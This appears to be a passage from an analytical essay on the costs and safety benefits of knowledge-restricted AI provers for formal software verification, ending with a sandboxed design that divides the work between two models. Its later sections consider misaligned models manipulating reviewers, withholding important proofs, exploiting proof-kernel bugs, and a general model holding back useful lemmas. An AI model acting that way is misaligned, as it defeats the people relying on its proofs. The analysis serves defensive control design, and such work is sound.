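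Older automated solvers have verified real systems for decades without any knowledge of the world. Tegmark and Omohundro note that by 2000, engineers routinely used them to check chip designs and critical software. These solvers are hand-written search programs, so they have no training data to restrict. Dafny and Verus still depend on such solvers, and a person or a language model supplies the key ideas.

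AlphaGeometry suggests a way to supply those ideas without general knowledge. In the control program, the missing idea was that every device holding a revoked key must appear in the program's record. Like the extra point D in the triangle, this condition is needed for the proof but isn't mentioned in the original claim. A small model could learn from machine-made examples to suggest such conditions, and a solver could test them. Making the examples would be the difficult part, because random programs look very little like an SSH server, whereas random diagrams often lead to theorems that resemble competition problems.

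## Could a knowledge-restricted prover compete?

A knowledge-restricted prover competes with a frontier model if a project that uses it can deliver the same verified artefact (a program, its specification and a proof that the kernel accepts) at a similar cost and by a similar date. A high benchmark score isn't enough if engineers have to spend weeks preparing every problem for the prover. But a prover that knows no English can compete if the people and tools that handle the English add little to the cost.

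Timing matters as much as cost. ARIA's cybersecurity teams get six weeks to build and verify each target, so a prover that takes ten weeks would be useless to them even if it were inexpensive.

### A break-even condition

A funder can compare the two routes by their cost per artefact. Building a restricted prover makes sense if:

F/N + c ≤ g + r

F is the cost of building the prover, and N is the number of artefacts it helps to verify before it becomes outdated. Verifying one artefact costs c with the restricted prover and g with the frontier model. The term r is the expected loss that the restriction avoids on each artefact, for example because a prover that knows nothing about people can't deceive the team. Costs common to both routes, such as the salaries of the people who approve the specification, cancel out.

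A convenient figure for F is £18m, the amount ARIA set aside for the machine-learning award it later cancelled. The true cost could be very different, because the award would have paid for fine-tuning frontier models, whereas a restricted prover has to start from random weights or from a restricted base model that someone also has to train.

ARIA's cybersecurity programme suggests a plausible N. If seven of its eight new projects build software, and each completes one target in each of seven sprints, the programme will produce 49 artefacts, or roughly 50. ARIA estimates that a team will budget up to £200,000 per sprint for computing. Let g be half of that, £100,000, and suppose, generously, that a smaller specialised network halves the bill, so that c is £50,000. The restricted route then costs:

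£18m/50 + £50,000 = £410,000

The frontier model costs £100,000, so the restriction has to avoid an expected loss of at least £310,000 per artefact. Cheaper computing can't make up the difference, because even if the restricted prover ran for free and the frontier model used the full £200,000, r would still have to be at least £160,000.

Spreading F over more artefacts helps a great deal, unless the restricted prover costs more to use than the frontier model. That could easily happen, because people would have to finish any proof it couldn't.

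| Artefacts (N) | Share of F per artefact | Smallest r if c is £50,000 | Smallest r if c is £120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | £360,000 | £310,000 | £380,000 |
| 360 | £50,000 | £0 | £70,000 |
| 1,000 | £18,000 | £0 (saves £32,000) | £38,000 |
| 10,000 | £1,800 | £0 (saves £48,200) | £21,800 |

At the lower running cost, 360 artefacts are enough to recover F even without any safety benefit. At the higher running cost, no number of artefacts can recover F, so the prover is worth building only for its safety benefit.

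Competing on price looks hopeless for small proofs. GPT-5.4 solved Yao's Lean problems for about 26 cents each, or roughly 20p. At that price, even a prover that cost nothing to run would have to solve 90 million such problems to recover £18m.

### How large the safety benefit would have to be

At the scale of ARIA's programme, the result depends on r, which nobody has measured. It is the product of two numbers:

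r = (p₁ − p₂) × D

Here p₁ is the probability that the frontier model's behaviour as a prover causes serious harm on one artefact, p₂ is the same probability for the restricted prover, and D is the cost of that harm. For r to reach £310,000 when D is £10m, the restriction has to lower the probability by about 3.1 percentage points. If D is £1bn, about 0.031 percentage points is enough. Someone verifying a hobby project can ignore the restriction, but it might be reasonable for the controls of a national power grid.

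Only the harm that remains after cheaper precautions belongs in r. A team can put a general model in a sandbox, fix the theorem statement in advance and use a second proof checker for far less than £18m. The risk of attacks on the kernel is mostly the same with either prover, because a restricted prover could find the same bugs.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes a bet about an AI-written proof of some important result that passes comparator, the tool for checking untrusted Lean proofs, but turns out to be flawed. The flaw would have to go unnoticed through at least 48 hours of discussion among experienced Lean users. The bettors agree that such a proof would be a sign of serious misalignment and of an urgent need to harden Lean. But it would increase r only if general knowledge had helped the model get the flawed proof past its readers. Otherwise it would be a reason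 to worry about every strong prover, restricted or not.

The buyer of a proof may also care less about r than the public does. A company pays g out of its own budget, but if the software fails, much of the damage falls on its customers and other firms. A restricted prover is therefore more likely to come from a public funder than from the market.

### Why projects choose general models

Teams free to choose have mostly chosen frontier models. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes work on VEIL, a cryptographic protocol. Even experts often take ten times as long to formalize a proof as to write it by hand, so Succinct had Claude do most of the formal work under human supervision.

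Slides from Lean describe how Ilya Sergey, at the National University of Singapore, verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker rejects programs that could change data while another part of the program is still using it. The formal development was 39,000 lines long. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but people still had to devise new proof strategies.

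AI companies also sell their general models to lawyers, programmers and schools, so a verification team can switch to next year's model without paying the full cost of developing it. People who want proofs would have to pay the whole cost of a restricted prover. ARIA may widen the gap by letting AI companies train general models with its tools.

A restricted prover also can't draft specifications, so its users would still need a general model or more experts. The Lean slides describe a Google team working on "unsafe" Rust, code for which the compiler does not enforce all of its usual memory checks. Such code accounts for about two-thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software, and programmers record the conditions for using it safely only in prose comments. The team's new tool, Anneal, lets programmers put Lean specifications next to the code. Someone who understands the comments still has to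 write those specifications, and Google designed Anneal with AI agents in mind.

Waiting for a restricted prover could also be expensive. ARIA estimates that preventing purely software-based attacks would be worth at least £1 trillion a year worldwide. It got this rough figure by taking the estimated cost of all cyberattacks and subtracting the share that relies on methods such as phishing. If waiting delayed even a thousandth of that benefit by a year, the loss would be about £1bn, more than 50 times F.

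### How fast the target moves

A restricted prover has to compete with the frontier models available when it is finished, not those available when its developers start. The best recent evidence of how fast frontier models are improving is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, computing use, staffing and surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, which Mowshowitz (2026) gives as March 2024 to October 2025 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

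Suppose developers spend two years building a restricted prover, the time ARIA's cancelled plan allowed for its machine-learning work, and it matches the frontier models that existed when they began. If frontier models kept improving at the older pace, the prover would be two years behind when finished, and if they improved twice as fast, the gap would equal four years of progress at the older pace.

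The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, which would put the prover from a little over two to nearly six years behind in those terms. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the result. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, including an index built from mathematics benchmarks.

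Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Lorica treats this as a limitation, since most real work is messier. But it makes the evidence more relevant to provers, because few tasks have a clearer measure of success than getting a kernel to accept a proof.

Faster progress also changes the break-even calculation by lowering N. If a prover stays useful for one year instead of two, it serves 25 artefacts instead of 50. Each artefact's share of F then doubles to £720,000, and the smallest r that justifies the prover rises from £310,000 to £670,000.

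### The Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture, proposed by the computer scientist Subhash Khot, concerns how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the best answer to a hard problem. One such problem is to split the machines in a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A known fast algorithm guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a huge family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

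The computer scientist Scott Aaronson counted 372 major results in the release. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that the proof of the conjecture and some of the other proofs have Lean certificates. He wrote the next day that apparently no human had yet understood more than a few of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and described its central construction as a completely new and bizarre kind of code.

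Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own as rumours of the AI proof spread. The developers of a restricted prover could likewise see a general system overtake years of their specialised work just before they finish.

The work also seems to have taken little computing. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. That average probably leaves out the problems the model failed to solve, and proofs about large programs may take far more computing. Still, a lower g makes it harder for a restricted prover to win on cost.

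The results came from an internal model that OpenAI had not released, so general models could already do more than the public ones showed. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the next landmark, just over six weeks later, when Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. In Arbital's dialogue, Alice had suggested giving this same problem to a sealed prover.

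A model trained only on mathematics and code could in principle have found these results, since their subjects have nothing to do with people or current events. They therefore don't prove that general knowledge is essential. The strictest kind of prover, trained on formal statements alone, would have had a much harder time. The Unique Games paper relies on earlier research, most of which exists only as English prose in journals. A strictly formal prover would have to rediscover those results or wait for someone to translate them into formal statements.

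### Whether a restricted prover has to keep up

Many software proofs don't need a prover that can settle famous conjectures. Proving that the WireGuard control program cuts off revoked devices will be no harder in 2028 than it is now. Once a restricted prover can do this within the build time, further progress in frontier models only lowers g, the cost of the alternative.

ARIA's teams would probably outgrow such a prover, because they choose a new target after every sprint and ARIA wants the targets to become harder. A company that maintains one control program needs a new proof several times a year, because each update can break the old one, but the difficulty stays much the same. If 100 companies each re-verify one product ten times a year, they need 1,000 proofs a year. These jobs are smaller than ARIA's targets, so the prover would save less on each, but the demand is steady.

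The choices projects have made are also weaker evidence for needing a frontier model than they seem. Succinct was testing whether language models could make formal verification practical, and the alternative it described was slow work by human experts. It did not compare Claude with a restricted prover, and no restricted prover with a record of verifying production software was available. Its choice shows only that Claude was convenient and good enough.

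Older projects managed without language models. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a programme called HACMS from 2012 to 2017 to build formally verified flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter. According to SoTA Letters, expert attackers could not break the software. The work needed a lot of specialist labour.

Proof search may also need less general knowledge than the rest of the work. When Google DeepMind compared geometry models with and without mathematical pretraining, they did about equally well. Nobody has run the same experiment on software proofs. A convincing version would train two models of the same size with the same computing budget, one on mathematics and code and the other on those plus general web text, then give both the same tools and the same proofs to find. This would let us estimate c much better than any of the figures above.

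The developers of a restricted prover can also use AI to speed up their work. They could use commercial models to write their training code and analyse their experiments without training the prover on anything those models wrote. Lorica reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up at Anthropic. The prover's developers would probably gain less, because they would not have Anthropic's unreleased models or its computing power.

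### Blocked sessions and restricted models

A project that relies on a commercial model must also accept the supplier's prices and rules. In 2026, those rules became much stricter for security work, the field ARIA chose for its first applications.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its generally available models have safeguards that "block most cyber work" because a model that helps a defender find and fix a flaw can also help an attacker exploit it. Approved security professionals can get models with fewer restrictions, through three levels of access. People applying on behalf of an organisation have to describe their security work and commit to certain security controls, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. Individuals can get only the Defense level.

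The safeguards sometimes stop ordinary defensive work. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026) describes how its author asked Claude Code to look for simple security problems in his own product. Claude found one he could fix with a single line, but the safeguards then halted the work. He objected to the terms for an exemption, which included proof of identity, a wait of several business days and the loss of any special agreement about how long Anthropic keeps his data. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) notes that Anthropic's usage policy expressly allows people to do security research on their own systems, and that a block does not in itself mean a user has broken the rules.

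Another user, van de Meer, had an easier time. His *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a session in which a classifier stopped Claude Opus 5.5 and passed the conversation to the weaker Opus 4.8. The notice said that the safeguards sometimes flag work unrelated to security. He applied to the programme that day and got access.

Neither user was writing formal proofs, and there seems to be no public case from 2026 of a company's model refusing a proof as such. But verification files could easily trigger the same classifiers. Van de Meer notes that these check the files a model reads as well as the user's messages. A specification for the control program has to describe an attacker who takes over a laptop and uses it to reach other machines, and a failed proof often reveals a way to break the program.

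Blocks can set back a team whose agent works overnight. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that a flagged request goes to a less capable model by default, and that users can have the conversation pause instead. The team may get fewer proofs if the model switches, or find in the morning that the agent did no work if the conversation paused.

Companies have also kept some models from the general public. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* discusses two examples, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber. It also reports that the security company Aisle reproduced many of the published Mythos findings with smaller public models, so losing access to the strongest model doesn't always stop the work.

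Cryptography may be the next area to be restricted. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. A team proving properties of a TLS server could run into those safeguards because it works with much the same material as an attacker.

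### Open-weight models as a fallback

techtipsy's author finished his analysis with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the EU, as KIberblick reports. A team with its own copy of the weights keeps its access and can run the model on an offline computer, which suits a sandboxed prover well.

A team's cheapest protection against a supplier's decisions is probably to make sure its tools also work with an open model. This costs far less than a new prover and can avoid most of the loss from an interruption in access or a price rise. Suppose a project has a £3m award and seven sprints, so each sprint costs about £430,000. A 10% chance of losing access for a whole sprint, with no work possible in the meantime, would mean an expected loss of £43,000 per artefact. A price rise that doubled g would add £100,000. The total, £143,000, is well below the £360,000 share of F that each of 50 artefacts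 would have to bear.

Switching to an open-weight general model doesn't reduce the risks that knowledge restriction is meant to address, because the model still contains a great deal of information about people. Supplier risk is a good reason for a team to hold its own weights, but not a strong one for leaving general knowledge out of them.

A knowledge-restricted prover might also face access limits. If it can prove that a program has no memory errors, its failed attempts will help locate the errors in programs that have them, so its developer or a government could limit it to approved users. The developer could rule out such limits only by releasing the weights, which would also make them available to attackers.

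### Dividing the work between two models

A project can use both a frontier model and a restricted prover. People and the frontier model write the world model and the specification, and the prover then searches for the proof. The prover runs on a separate computer, without access to the web or to the discussion that led to the specification.

For the control program, people and the general model would first agree on the rule about who may hold whose key. A script would then copy the program and its Lean definitions, remove the comments and replace names like "Revoked" and "Holds" with arbitrary ones like "P1" and "P2". The prover would receive these files and a copy of Lean's library, with nothing in English.

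Suppose the revocation routine again leaves an old key on the file server. The prover handles the other events but can't prove one remaining goal, in effect that P2 becomes false after event 4. The script restores the original names, and an engineer sees that the problem is the file server's key. The general model corrects the routine and the prover tries again. When it succeeds, the script restores the names in the proof, and the kernel checks the result against the original statement.

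The team should check returned files in a sandbox, or accept only finished proof terms, the complete formal proofs that tactics produce. People should also have to approve any change to the specification, but not every change to the program, because each version of the program still needs a valid proof.

If a person had to transfer each attempt by hand, the design might be too slow. At half a working day per exchange, 40 exchanges would take 20 of the 30 working days in a six-week build. A script can do most of this work, as long as people review the important changes.

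| Risk | Effect of the divided design |
|---|---|
| The prover manipulates a reviewer | Almost removes it |
| The prover recognises important proofs and withholds them | Reduces it, if names and comments give nothing away |
| The specification fails to forbid some harm | None, since a general model still helps to write it |
| The program does something harmful that no rule forbids | None, if a general model writes the program |
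| The proof exploits a bug in the kernel | Little or none |
| A supplier cuts off access | Protects the proof search but not the drafting |

The most awkward choice is how much to let the general model help the prover. If a restricted prover misses the condition that every device with a revoked key must appear in the program's record, the general model could suggest it as a formal lemma. This can't make the final theorem false, because the prover still has to prove the lemma. But if the prover comes to depend on such suggestions, a misaligned general model could withhold useful ones for the proofs that matter most, which would again expose the project to selective failure.

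The design also changes the break-even calculation, because the project still pays for a frontier model to do the drafting. If drafting costs £40,000 of the £100,000 in the earlier example, the restricted prover can save at most £60,000 on each artefact. To recover £18m from that saving, it would have to be used on 300 artefacts, even if it cost nothing to run.

Much of the protection comes from the separation itself, which a team could also apply to an open-weight general model. That model would have learned how to persuade people but would have almost no way to reach them. It might still recognise WireGuard from the structure of the code, but so might a prover trained on public software. Only a prover trained on purely formal material would be very unlikely to recognise it, and that prover would probably be the worst at writing the proofs.

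A team could build the barrier now, with an open-weight model behind it, and try a restricted prover later. Both would receive the same files and return the same kind of proof, so the team could test them on the same 20 targets and compare their costs.
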